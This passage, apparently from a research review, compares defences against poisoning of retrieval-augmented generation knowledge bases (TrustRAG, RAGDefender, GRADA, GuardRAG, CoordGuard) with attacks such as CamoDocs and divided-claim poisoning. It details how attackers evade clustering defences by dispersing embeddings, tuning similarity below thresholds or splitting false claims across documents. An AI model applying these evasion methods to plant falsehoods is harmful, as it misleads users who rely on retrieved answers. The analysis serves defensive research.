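Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested dispersion more directly in *CamoDocs*. They planted ten documents per question and ran their attack against the full TrustRAG defence, with and without a step that replaces words to spread the embeddings apart. On HotpotQA, with Llama 3.1 writing the answers, the step raised the ASR from 11.5% to 28.7%. Conflict resolution was active in both cases, so it did not make up for the loss of clustering. Llama could answer only 37% of these questions without documents, so it had little knowledge to check the false claims against.

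Conflict resolution therefore provides most of TrustRAG's resistance to a single poisoned document. It probably also provides much of the resistance that remains when poisoned documents are dispersed, although clustering still matters in that case.

### How TrustRAG performed in other researchers' tests

Jin and colleagues tested TrustRAG against nine attacks with five poisoned documents per question. On Natural Questions, it reduced the attack success rate from 60–95% to 0–7%. Across all their tests, the attack success rate averaged about 9%.

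In the simplest attack, whose documents all follow one formula, poisoned documents still made up 87% of the retrieved documents after TrustRAG's filtering, but the attack success rate was only 2%. This shows that conflict resolution provided almost all of the protection. K-means may have had nothing to separate because the documents were nearly identical.

Jin and colleagues also used their questions about wrongly flagged documents to measure how TrustRAG affects retrieval. The retriever found an average of 93.8% of the source documents without a defence and 64.1% with TrustRAG, although the sample was not chosen to be hard for TrustRAG. One would expect a loss of about this size from a defence that removes 15% to 29% of genuine documents when there is no attack.

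The loss can be much larger when the model cannot answer from memory. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about fictional events. Without any attack, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%. With no documents, the model scored 3%. On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed only 13% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49% to 44%.

Jung and colleagues tried similarity thresholds from 0.10 to 0.99 on NeoQA, but accuracy never rose above 13%. At 0.99, clustering should remove little, so conflict resolution probably causes much of the loss. A model with no information about an event may treat true documents about it as unreliable. This is a serious problem for RAG, which developers often use to supply information the model lacks.

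Jung and colleagues also found that one persuasive document can be more effective against TrustRAG than ten similar ones. Across three datasets and three open-weight models, PoisonedRAG succeeded 6% to 14% of the time with ten documents. CorruptRAG succeeded 15% to 36% of the time with one, probably because its claim that the correct answer is outdated also undermines the model's own memory. On HotpotQA with TrustRAG, CorruptRAG succeeded 19.4% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini but only 3.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5.

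RAG Security Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, covers 13 attacks and seven defences. Defences that only try to detect poisoned documents had a negligible effect on most attacks. Defences that change the prompts or the retrieval process worked against attacks that make a system refuse to answer, but gave little protection against those that aim for a particular wrong answer. Hybrid defences, which combine detection with such changes, consistently did best but stopped the attacks only partially. TrustRAG's design fits the hybrid description, and the importance of conflict resolution in its results is consistent with hybrid defences doing best.

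### RAGDefender's two ways of counting

*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) presents RAGDefender, which uses no language model and takes about 0.8 seconds per question. It first uses one of two methods to estimate how many of the retrieved documents are poisoned, then decides which ones they are.

For questions that one document can answer, RAGDefender repeatedly merges the most similar documents or groups until two clusters remain. To decide which cluster is more likely to be poisoned, it picks the five words with the highest TF-IDF scores, a measure that favors words frequent in one text but rare in the others. It then counts the documents that contain at least three of these words. If more than half do, it uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate of the number of poisoned documents, and otherwise the size of the smaller one. For example, if ten documents form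 clusters of seven and three, the estimate is seven when six documents contain enough of the words and three when only four do. The estimate is never zero, so by this rule RAGDefender removes at least one document even when there is no attack.

For questions that require several documents, such as those in HotpotQA, RAGDefender calculates each document's mean and median similarity to the others. It counts the documents for which both values are above the typical value for the whole set. The typical value for the medians is itself a median, and no more than half of a set can be above its median, so this method can never flag a majority. If eight of ten documents are poisoned, at least three of them will remain.

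RAGDefender ranks all pairs of documents by cosine similarity. If it estimates that three documents are poisoned, it selects the three most similar pairs, because three documents form three pairs. It then scores each document by summing the squared similarities of its selected pairs, and removes the three documents with the highest scores.

Genuine documents that resemble each other can distort this ranking. Suppose poisoned documents A, B and C have similarities of 0.95 (A-B), 0.94 (A-C) and 0.93 (B-C), and two genuine documents have a similarity of 0.96. The three most similar pairs are the genuine pair, A-B and A-C. A scores 1.79, each genuine document 0.92, B 0.90 and C 0.88. RAGDefender would remove A and both genuine documents and keep the poisoned documents B and C.

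### RAGDefender's results and adaptive tests

Kim and colleagues measured attack size as the ratio of poisoned to genuine documents. On Natural Questions, each question had five genuine documents, so a ratio of four meant 20 poisoned ones. At that ratio, with GPT-4o writing the answers, the attack success rate under their defense was 3% for PoisonedRAG and two other attacks, compared with 54% to 84% under RobustRAG.

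RAGDefender caught 94% of the 20 poisoned documents, or about 19 per question. It removes as many documents as it estimates are poisoned, and that estimate averaged 21.4, so it must also have removed between two and three of the five genuine documents per question. This did little harm in this test because only one of the five contained the answer and the other four were only loosely related to the question.

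The loosely related documents also made the poisoned ones easier to find. On MS-MARCO, the average similarity was 0.976 among poisoned documents and 0.309 among genuine ones. Jiao and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they used a different encoder and compared documents that a retriever had fetched.

Kim and colleagues tested four adaptive attacks on MS-MARCO with twice as many poisoned documents as genuine ones. In one, the attacker tried to minimise the cosine similarity between the documents, and RAGDefender reduced the ASR from 97% to 15%. In the others, the ASR under RAGDefender was 12% with synonym substitution, 8% with paraphrasing, and 13% with a mixture of methods. Against ordinary PoisonedRAG at the same ratio, it was 4% to 10%, depending on the model. Lowering the similarity seems to have helped the attacker only a little.

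The results of the adaptive tests do not include how similar the poisoned documents still were. This matters because RAGDefender ranks pairs by similarity instead of applying a fixed threshold. If an attacker reduced the similarity of the poisoned documents from 0.98 to 0.60, they would still form the most similar pairs when genuine documents have a similarity of about 0.31, but would rank below genuine pairs at 0.77, roughly the average in Jiao and colleagues' data. The adaptive tests show that RAGDefender can withstand modest variation when the genuine documents are very different from each other, which is an easy case for it.

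In another test, the attacker planted several groups of documents for one question, with each group supporting a different wrong answer. With ten times as many poisoned documents as genuine ones on Natural Questions, RAGDefender reduced the ASR from 99% to 18%. The documents within each group were still similar, so RAGDefender could find close pairs. An attacker who gave every document its own false claim, as in the Adaptive Tampering Attack, would leave fewer of these pairs.

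### GRADA's graph of similar documents

In *GRADA*, Zheng, Gema and colleagues (2025) observe that attackers make poisoned documents resemble the question but ignore how they relate to genuine documents. They report an average similarity of about 0.82 among genuine documents for the same question and 0.35 between poisoned and genuine ones.

GRADA fetches ten documents instead of five and links them in a graph, weighting each link by the similarity of the two documents. It then ranks them with a method based on PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Every document starts with the same score and repeatedly passes most of it to its neighbours, in proportion to the weights. Documents with strong links to many others end up with high scores. GRADA gives the top five to the language model.

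The strongest version subtracts a penalty for similarity to the question:

weight = max(sim(x, y) − 0.4 × [sim(x, question) + sim(y, question)], 0)

Suppose two genuine documents have a similarity of 0.82 to each other and 0.6 each to the question. Their link has a weight of 0.82 − 0.4 × (0.6 + 0.6), or 0.34. A poisoned document with a similarity of 0.95 to the question and 0.35 to one of the genuine documents gets no link to it, because 0.35 − 0.4 × (0.95 + 0.6) is negative. Two poisoned documents with a similarity of 0.93 to each other and 0.95 each to the question would still be linked, with a weight of 0.17. A large enough group of them could therefore keep its scores high.

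Zheng and colleagues avoided that problem in their main tests by planting only one document per question. They argue that a clustering algorithm could merge repeated poisoned documents beforehand, but this would work only if the documents were similar enough to cluster. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of black-box PoisonedRAG with GPT-3.5 Turbo. BM25 measures shared words, giving more weight to rare ones.

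| How GRADA measures similarity | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| Embeddings | 49% | 26% | 29% |
| BM25 | 45% | 14% | 17% |
| BM25 with penalty | 10% | 3% | 9% |

Embeddings gave the weakest protection. Much of the improvement came from the penalty, which is particularly effective against PoisonedRAG because PoisonedRAG's documents contain a copy of the question. Zheng and colleagues found that the copy does not help persuade the model. When they removed it from already retrieved documents, the average ASR rose from 54% to 59%. An attacker who can get documents retrieved without the copy therefore has good reason to leave it out, which would make the penalty less effective.

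GRADA can also reduce accuracy on HotpotQA, where the answer often depends on two documents about different subjects. These documents may not resemble each other, so GRADA can drop one of them. Without an attack, the share of exactly correct answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 64% to 50% with the penalty, but on Natural Questions it rose from 59% to 62%.

GRADA weakens as the number of poisoned documents grows. When half of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned, the version with the penalty reduced the ASR by 27%, while the embedding version was hardly better than no defence. Zheng and colleagues state that GRADA assumes poisoned documents are in the minority, and report no adaptive test.

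Varying the poisoned documents affects GRADA differently from the other two defences. If an attacker only makes them less similar to one another, the links between them would weaken and their scores would fall. But if the attacker makes each one more like the genuine documents, its links to those documents become stronger and GRADA is more likely to keep it. A single altered copy of a genuine document would therefore probably rank highly in GRADA, and TrustRAG's clustering would have no poisoned group to find.

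## GuardRAG and poisoned documents split into groups

GuardRAG, which Jiao and colleagues published in October 2026, uses the distances between the documents retrieved for each question to decide how many clusters there are, then removes at most one cluster. By contrast, TrustRAG always sorts the documents into two clusters, and RAGDefender has to estimate how many of them are poisoned. Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG against two attackers who tried to break up the poisoned cluster, and on genuine documents that agree with each other.

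### How GuardRAG finds a cluster to remove

GuardRAG needs no training and makes no calls to a language model. It handles each question in five steps:

1. The retriever fetches ten documents instead of the usual five.
2. If two documents have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, GuardRAG drops the lower-ranked one as a near-duplicate.
3. It embeds the remaining documents and calculates a distance threshold for this question.
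4. It starts with every document on its own and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It stops when the average distance between the documents in one cluster and those in the other exceeds the threshold.
5. It scores each cluster of three or more documents and removes the one with the highest score. If no cluster is that large, it keeps everything.

*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier defence, RAGuard, that also fetches extra documents. The threshold in GuardRAG's third step is more unusual. GuardRAG finds each document's distance to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and sets the threshold at the midpoint of the largest gap between consecutive distances. For the question about Kasper Schmeichel's father, the five poisoned documents had nearest-neighbour distances of 0.32 to 0.36, and the other five had distances of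 0.61 to 0.95. The threshold was therefore 0.49, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.88. The poisoned documents formed one cluster and the others stayed separate.

A threshold that adapts to the question worked better than a fixed one. With a fixed distance of 0.6, GuardRAG caught 83% to 89% of the poisoned documents, depending on the dataset, and removed 8% to 24% of the genuine ones. With the adaptive threshold, it caught 95% to 100% and removed 3% to 10%.

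When nobody has attacked a question, the largest jump can produce a threshold so high that unrelated documents merge. Jiao and colleagues therefore capped the threshold. They retrieved ten genuine documents for each of 300 questions and found an average distance of 0.877, a cosine similarity of about 0.62. They multiplied this by 0.8 to get a cap of 0.702, a similarity of about 0.75. If the threshold exceeds the cap, GuardRAG sets the threshold to zero, so no documents merge and it removes no cluster.

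The cap is specific to the encoder. GuardRAG uses *bge-large-en-v1.5*, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI). BAAI states in the encoder's documentation that similarities from its BGE models fall roughly between 0.6 and 1. Version 1.5 reduces this crowding, but BAAI still advises users to choose thresholds from their own data.

Even with this encoder, the cap does not reliably keep genuine documents apart. In the same researchers' attack tests, genuine documents for the same question were only 0.65 to 0.68 apart on average, which is below the cap. The method can also be sensitive to small changes in the threshold. For the question about Macungie, GuardRAG removed the true documents along with the false ones. The apartment listings were 0.82 from their nearest neighbour, which created the largest jump and put the threshold at 0.697. A threshold 0.005 higher would have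 exceeded the cap, and GuardRAG would have kept all five poisoned documents.

GuardRAG calculates a cluster's score as

score = cos(q, μ) × ln(n + 1) × 1/(σ + ε)

Here q is the question's embedding, μ is the average of the embeddings in the cluster, n is the number of documents in the cluster, and σ is the average distance of their embeddings from μ. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A cluster scores highly if it is relevant to the question, large and compact.

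Suppose five poisoned documents have a relevance of 0.9 and an average distance from their centre of 0.24. Their score is 0.9 × 1.79 / 0.24, or about 6.7. Three genuine documents with a relevance of 0.85 and an average distance of 0.39 score about 3.0. Most of the difference comes from compactness, since adding two more genuine documents without changing the other values would raise their score only to 3.9.

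### Results and the effect of fetching more documents

Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG with five poisoned documents per question and 100 questions per dataset. The table gives the average attack success rate (ASR) over six language models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5. The figures in brackets show the share of poisoned documents removed.

| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
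| Black-box PoisonedRAG | 4.0% (100%) | 0.8% (100%) | 8.0% (95%) |
| White-box PoisonedRAG | 6.0% (99%) | 5.7% (98%) | 16.2% (87%) |
| POISONCRAFT | 2.2% (99%) | 4.5% (98%) | 2.7% (99%) |

The weakest result is for white-box PoisonedRAG on MS-MARCO, the same combination whose documents most often split between clusters in the researchers' distance measurements.

Without a defence, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 77% to 87% of questions with Llama-2-13B and 23% to 40% with GPT-4o. GuardRAG reduced these rates to between 0% and 8%. ReliabilityRAG, a defence that favours documents that do not contradict each other, left them at 30% to 48%.

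Some of the remaining successes may not be real. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained the target answer, and a reply as correct if it contained the right answer. With GPT-5 on Natural Questions, POISONCRAFT had an ASR of 13%, yet 99% of the replies were counted as correct, so at least 12 of the 100 replies contained both answers.

Another test separated the effect of clustering from that of fetching more documents. It used HotpotQA, Llama-2-13B and three poisoned documents per question.

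| Method | Documents fetched | ASR | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 5 | 76% | 22% |
| No filtering | 10 | 74% | 26% |
| Clustering | 5 | 8% | 60% |
| Full GuardRAG | 10 | 3% | 86% |

Clustering stops most of the attack, while the extra documents mainly help the model answer correctly. Without them, if the retriever fetches five documents and GuardRAG removes three, the model has only two left.

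### Why splitting the documents fails

An attacker who knows that GuardRAG removes one cluster might split the poisoned documents into several clusters. Jiao and colleagues tested this with a group of three documents and a group of two, each with a distinct meaning. They also tested a stronger attacker who chose documents for their dispersion. The table compares both attacks with the ordinary black-box attack on HotpotQA, with Llama-2-13B writing the answers.

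| Attack | ASR without defence | ASR with GuardRAG | Poisoned documents removed | Correct answers with GuardRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 6% | 100% | 88% |
| Groups of three and two | 76% | 6% | 99% | 88% |
| Chosen for dispersion | 77% | 23% | 72% | 64% |

Splitting the documents into two groups did not help the attacker. GuardRAG removes only one cluster per question, and never one with fewer than three documents. If the groups had formed separate clusters, it could have removed only the group of three, which is 60% of the poisoned documents, apart from any near-duplicates. It removed 99%, so the two groups must nearly always have ended up in the same cluster.

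The way GuardRAG sets its threshold helps explain this. After the split, each poisoned document still has at least one close neighbour in its own group, so all five nearest-neighbour distances stay small. The largest jump in these distances is still between the poisoned and genuine documents, and the threshold falls in the middle of it. With the threshold from the Schmeichel example, the groups would have to be more than 0.49 apart on average to stay separate, while ordinary black-box documents on HotpotQA are about 0.35 apart. The researchers do not report the distance between their two groups, but it was evidently too small to keep them separate.

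Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, found that even documents with conflicting claims stay close together. Their defence, CoordGuard, links documents that are unusually similar to each other and relevant to the question. It scores each linked group by multiplying its average similarity, average relevance and the logarithm of one plus its size, then removes the highest-scoring group. The score is almost the same as GuardRAG's, but CoordGuard, unlike GuardRAG, can remove a group of two.

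In one test on Natural Questions, three poisoned documents supported the same false answer with incompatible evidence. The ASR without a defence rose from 56% to 68%, perhaps because the documents seemed more independent. With CoordGuard, it went from 15% to 14%. These rates cover only questions for which the retriever fetched at least one poisoned document. In another test, each document gave a different wrong answer, and CoordGuard still found a group in 94% of cases. Li and colleagues attribute this to the documents all naming the person or thing in the question.

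This makes it less likely that the Adaptive Tampering Attack could avoid detection just by varying its falsehoods. But the tests used short passages that a language model wrote from scratch. Altered versions of different genuine documents would probably be more spread out, so GuardRAG might group them with genuine documents and remove both, or leave them all in place.

Splitting the poisoned documents could still work if the groups were far enough apart, because GuardRAG would remove at most one group and keep any group of two. If only one or two poisoned documents are retrieved, it cannot remove them unless they join a cluster with genuine ones. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens when the retriever fetches few poisoned documents, but they report no success rates for fewer than three. CoordGuard is also weaker against a single document. When Li and colleagues varied only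 the number of poisoned documents, the ASR against CoordGuard was 21% with one, 7% with two and 8% with three.

### Why choosing dispersed documents partly works

The stronger attacker wrote 15 candidate documents for each question and used GuardRAG's feedback to select five that were less concentrated but still likely to be retrieved. This raised the ASR under GuardRAG from 6% to 23%.

Unlike splitting, this selection can leave a poisoned document without a close neighbour. If the poisoned documents in the Schmeichel example had nearest-neighbour distances spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.60, and the distances for the genuine documents stayed the same, the gap between the poisoned and genuine documents would almost disappear. The largest jump would be between two genuine documents, at 0.80 and 0.95, and the threshold would be about 0.88. That is above the cap, so GuardRAG would remove nothing.

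The attack was only partly successful, probably because the attacker had just 15 candidates to choose from, all written about the same question. GuardRAG removed an average of 3.6 of every five poisoned documents. It may have removed all five for most questions and none for the rest, because the cap would tend to produce that pattern. If it removed none for 28% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 77% of those, they would contribute about 22 percentage points to the ASR, close to the observed 23%. However, the researchers do not report how the removals were distributed.

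Without a defence, dispersing the documents left the ASR at 77%. In the CleanBase tests, however, replacing words to disperse the documents weakened the attack. Choosing among complete documents may avoid this weakening, but it also evaded detection less often.

CoordGuard's results follow a similar pattern. When an attacker selected documents to lower its score, the ASR under the defence rose from 18% to 22%. When the attacker also selected for persuasiveness, the ASR rose from 17% to 23% with the defence and from 59% to 74% without it. An attack that Li and colleagues designed to make the documents less coordinated reached an ASR of 29% under the defence.

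Varied wording can even make an attack more effective. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) reports a test in which the language model Qwen2.5-72B received six poisoned documents and four genuine ones. The model gave the attacker's target answer to 4% of questions when the poisoned documents were near-identical copies, and to 23% when their wording varied.

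### What happens when genuine documents agree

GuardRAG has no minimum score for removing a cluster, so if three genuine documents form a cluster, it removes them even when nobody has attacked the question. Jiao and colleagues measured the damage in three tests without poisoned documents. The first used ordinary retrieved documents, the second added near-identical copies of correct passages, and the third added reworded versions instead. The last two columns give averages per question, out of ten documents.

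| Genuine documents | Correct answers | Genuine documents removed | Near-duplicates dropped | Documents removed as a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 11.4% | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| With near-identical copies | 90% | 27.2% | 2.22 | 0.50 |
| With reworded versions | 72% | 35.6% | 0.00 | 3.56 |

The copies did no harm because GuardRAG kept one and dropped the rest. The reworded versions were too different to count as near-duplicates but similar enough to form clusters, which GuardRAG removed entirely. The researchers do not report accuracy on the reworded documents without GuardRAG, but extra correct passages should make the questions easier, so the removals probably caused most of the drop in accuracy.

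The result for ordinary documents may also be better than it would be on other datasets. The test appears to use HotpotQA, the paper's default dataset, where Li and colleagues found that CoordGuard reduced accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points. On Natural Questions with no attack, their version that always removes the top group reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 19.2%. For 80% of the questions where accuracy fell, the removed group contained the only documents that supported the correct answer. Near-duplicates accounted for 1% of these cases, so dropping extra copies would hardly have helped.

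The share of genuine documents that clustering removes varies widely between knowledge bases. Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's clustering stage removed 1.4% of genuine documents on medical text but 66.5% on financial text. Of the 21 defence evaluations they surveyed, 12 did not report a false positive rate for the settings the defence would use in practice.

Genuine documents often agree with each other. *One Fact, Many Places*, a 2026 paper on repeated evidence in long documents, examined 200 questions, each with 15 candidate passages and images. For 52% of the questions, more than one candidate supported the same necessary fact. Not all of these candidates would have similar embeddings, but a defence cannot treat agreement as unusual.

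### Telling coordination from honest agreement

Lee and Kim measured how often different similarity thresholds flag reworded poison and genuine documents, using cosine similarities from the encoder E5.

| Similarity threshold | Groups of reworded poisoned documents flagged | Genuine pairs on the same topic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

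The columns count different things, so they don't show that the middle threshold is a good compromise. A group of six documents contains 15 pairs. If one similar pair were enough to flag a group, and the pairs were independent, a 1.8% error rate per pair would flag about 24% of genuine groups of six. Real pairs are not independent, so the true figure would probably be lower.

Li and colleagues tested whether CoordGuard's score could distinguish attacked questions from ordinary ones. When one of each was compared, the attacked question had the higher score 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. They also tried a version that removes a group only when the score is higher than for 80% of ordinary questions. With Contriever as the encoder, this version kept accuracy without an attack at 31.5%, but its ASR was 33%. The version that always removes a group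 had an ASR of 17% with E5 as the encoder.

They conclude that "geometry audits coordination, not truth", but similar embeddings do not establish coordination either. Two journalists who interview different witnesses may write very similar reports, and two versions of one press release may look quite different. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) treats sources as independent only if their evidence was gathered separately, such as through different interviews or measurements. By that standard, a passage and its reworded version count as one source. GuardRAG's clusters of reworded passages did share an origin, but nobody had planted them to deceive.

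Shared mistakes are better evidence of a common origin than shared facts. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), which studies how to detect copied data, explains that independent sources often agree on the truth but rarely make the same error. Five documents that all name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI would look suspicious only to someone who already knew the answer was wrong. The paper proposes estimating the truth, each source's accuracy and the links between sources together, and repeatedly updating all three. But if poisoned documents outnumber genuine ones in the retrieved set, this method could start from the false answer and treat the genuine documents as inaccurate.

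As with CleanBase, keeping one document from each suspicious group would retain some poisoned documents as well as some genuine evidence. When Li and colleagues kept the most central document, accuracy without an attack recovered to 27.7%, but the ASR rose to 49%.

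## CamoDocs and Micro-Collaborative Poisoning as tests of clustering defences

CamoDocs and Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, two attacks from 2026, make poisoned documents less conspicuous. CamoDocs, which Jung and colleagues published in August, mixes false and harmless text within each document and alters words to push the embeddings apart. Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, from September, divides a false claim among several documents. The Adaptive Tampering Attack varies the kind of falsehood, while another attack, Divide and Doubt, varies only how the documents are written. Jung and colleagues tested CamoDocs against a clustering defence, but nobody has tested Micro-Collaborative Poisoning against one. The closest evidence comes from InceptionRAG, which divides a claim between two documents.

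### How Jung and colleagues tested CamoDocs

Each CamoDocs document joins a harmless passage about the question's subject to a misleading one. The attacker replaces words only in the harmless part and leaves out the copy of the question that PoisonedRAG includes.

The attacker can add documents but cannot inspect the retriever or the answering model, so it uses a public encoder in place of the system's own. Jung and colleagues planted ten documents for each of 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. The retriever, Contriever in the main tests, fetched five documents per question. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, and agreed with human annotators on 93% of the answers they checked.

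Of the seven defences in the main tests, only TrustRAG uses clustering. Isolation Forest also examines embeddings, but it discards the two most unusual documents instead of looking for a tight group. Query detection removes documents that contain a near-copy of the question. Divide-and-Vote has the model answer from each document separately and takes the majority answer. The table gives the ASR when Llama 3.1 writes the answers, with PoisonedRAG first and CamoDocs second in each cell.

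| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query detection | 8% / 75% | 7% / 40% | 12% / 28% |
| Divide-and-Vote | 55% / 59% | 51% / 22% | 49% / 20% |
| RobustRAG | 53% / 53% | 41% / 25% | 46% / 20% |
| Isolation Forest | 62% / 76% | 65% / 42% | 59% / 25% |
| Language-model filter | 60% / 71% | 58% / 36% | 59% / 29% |
| Reranking | 62% / 62% | 65% / 47% | 64% / 35% |
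| TrustRAG | 8% / 29% | 6% / 9% | 12% / 16% |

Jung and colleagues do not report the ASR without a defence. For CamoDocs, it is probably close to the ASR in the query detection row, because that filter looks for a copy of the question and the CamoDocs documents don't contain one.

CamoDocs looks strong mainly on HotpotQA. On the other two datasets, it beats PoisonedRAG only against query detection and TrustRAG, and its average over the seven defences is lower than PoisonedRAG's (32% versus 42% on Natural Questions, and 25% versus 43% on MS-MARCO). The pattern is the same for the other two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Mixtral.

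TrustRAG was the most effective defence against CamoDocs on every dataset, and it held the attack's ASR on HotpotQA to 24% with GPT-5.4-mini and 8% with Claude Haiku 4.5. A single CorruptRAG document succeeded more often against TrustRAG than ten CamoDocs documents in all nine combinations of dataset and open-weight model, although query detection stops CorruptRAG easily. When Jung and colleagues planted ten CorruptRAG documents instead of one, CorruptRAG's ASR against TrustRAG on HotpotQA fell from 30% to 8% because the extra documents gave the clustering stage a group to find.

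### How much clustering still helps

TrustRAG's clustering missed most of the CamoDocs documents. On HotpotQA with Llama 3.1, these documents filled 94% of the retrieved slots before filtering and 70% afterwards, so TrustRAG removed about a quarter of them. There is no matching figure for PoisonedRAG.

The ASR was nevertheless only 29%, far below the 75% or so that CamoDocs probably achieves without a defence. Jung and colleagues also tested a version that replaced k-means with DBSCAN, which forms a cluster only where enough documents lie within a set distance of each other. DBSCAN removed no documents, so conflict resolution was the only protection, and the ASR was 37% to 39%. Conflict resolution therefore seems to account for most of the reduction, roughly halving the ASR, while k-means lowers it by about another nine points.

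The DBSCAN test is weaker evidence against density-based clustering in general. CamoDocs documents had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 under TrustRAG's encoder, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.56 between embeddings of length 1. DBSCAN should therefore have grouped many of them when its distance threshold was 0.6 or more, but it left at least 95% of all documents ungrouped at every setting. One possible reason is that the embeddings were not scaled to length 1, in which case the thresholds tried may have been too short to group even PoisonedRAG's documents. Jung and colleagues do not report how DBSCAN performed against PoisonedRAG.

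CamoDocs also evades TrustRAG's default similarity threshold, which was 0.88 in these tests, by a small margin. With random word replacements, the documents had an average similarity of 0.90, and the ASR was 16%. The optimised replacements lowered the similarity to 0.84 and raised the ASR to 29%. A defender might therefore recover much of the lost protection by lowering the threshold.

The only retuning experiment supports this. On NeoQA, the questions about fictional events, lowering the threshold from 0.88 to 0.80 cut the ASR from 23% to 12%. Accuracy without an attack fell by only about one point, but TrustRAG had already made the system nearly useless on that dataset. Jung and colleagues did not try other thresholds on HotpotQA, where TrustRAG harms ordinary answers much less.

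Planting more documents also helps the defender. With 25 CamoDocs documents per question instead of ten, TrustRAG removed about half of those retrieved, and the ASR fell to 19%.

### What CamoDocs gives up

Leaving the question out of the poisoned documents makes them harder to retrieve on some datasets. When Jung and colleagues put it back, the ASR under Isolation Forest rose from 42% to 71% on Natural Questions and from 25% to 70% on MS-MARCO. It stayed at 76% on HotpotQA, where PoisonedRAG's supporting passages also didn't need a copy of the question. But adding the question brings the documents closer together, and the ASR against TrustRAG on HotpotQA fell from 29% to 10%.

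Jung and colleagues express this conflict between retrieval and dispersion as an equation. If x₁ to xₙ are the embeddings of the poisoned documents, c is their average and q is the question's embedding, then

average of ‖xᵢ − q‖² = average of ‖xᵢ − c‖² + ‖c − q‖²

The left-hand side is the documents' average squared distance from the question, and the first term on the right is their dispersion. The last term cannot be negative, so the dispersion is at most the average squared distance, and the two are equal only when the documents are centred exactly on the question. As with Schubert's inequality, the constraint is weaker for retrievers that rank by dot product.

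The word replacements also make the documents harder to read. The attack includes a step that favours more natural words, which reduced the documents' average perplexity from 739 to 401. The text can still be odd, as in a passage about a rock compilation that mentions Skype and Snapchat for no apparent reason. Jung and colleagues did not ask people to rate the text.

They did test a perplexity filter, and the ASR remained at 76%. However, they set its threshold at the highest perplexity of any genuine document retrieved, about 20,500. A document with a perplexity of 400 easily passes such a filter, so the result is little evidence of how a stricter one would perform. The language-model filter is a better test of whether the odd wording makes the documents detectable. They instructed it to reject irrelevant, contradictory or suspicious text, yet the ASR on HotpotQA was still 71%.

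### Dividing a claim among five documents

In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) have a language model write five short passages for each question. Each passage is mostly harmless text but hints at the false answer in a different way from the others, so the attack depends on the retriever fetching several of them together. The attacker knows the question and the correct answer, and can add documents to one or two databases.

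The experiments cover 100 matched pairs of questions from HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Pereira and colleagues compared three retrievers: BM25, an encoder from the BGE family, and one that follows links between related documents. Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b wrote the answers. None of the 108 configurations included a defence. The researchers did not measure how similar the passages' embeddings were, so the study offers no direct evidence about clustering.

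They used regression to estimate how each design choice changed the ASR, and compared the results with those for a direct attack that Pereira, Maia and colleagues had tested in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026). The table gives the changes in percentage points. Two cells are empty because each paper lists only its five largest effects.

| Change to the system | Direct attack | Divided claim |
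|---|---|---|
| Second database also poisoned | +6.2 | +11.0 |
| Second database added | −4.4 | −8.4 |
| Five documents retrieved instead of two | | +7.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | +8.8 |
| Link-following retriever instead of BM25 | −14.3 | −6.4 |
| BGE encoder instead of BM25 | −7.3 | |

Pereira and colleagues conclude that the divided attack relies more on weak signals adding up across documents. The figures fit that explanation, but the direct attack appears to plant only one passage per question. Any attack with five passages might gain more from retrieving more documents, even if each stated the whole claim. A fairer comparison would give both attacks the same number of passages.

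Poisoning both databases helped the attacker more than any other change, but it might also make the attack easier to detect. If both databases receive the same passages, each passage has an exact copy, and the two have a cosine similarity of 1. The five passages also share a subject, a generator and the question's main terms. Li and colleagues' defence could usually group even documents that gave different wrong answers, so spreading hints across several passages may not keep their embeddings apart.

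The evidence for stealth comes from a scoring system that Pereira and colleagues designed themselves. It gives each sentence up to 100 points for visible signs of poisoning and labels it poisoned at 70 or more. Naming the false answer earns 45 points, with more if the sentence also contains key terms from the question. All other signs total at most 60 points, so a sentence that never names the false answer cannot be labelled poisoned. An attack built on hints is therefore almost guaranteed to appear stealthy by this measure. The system also scores each document separately, whereas clustering compares documents with each other.

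### Dividing a claim between two documents

In *InceptionRAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split a false claim across documents and test this attack against RAGDefender, which groups similar documents. In their example, the attacker wants the system to say that Argentina won the 2018 World Cup. One document says that Argentina won a different competition, and the other says that the same team won that competition and the 2018 World Cup. Neither document states the false answer, but a model that reads both can infer it.

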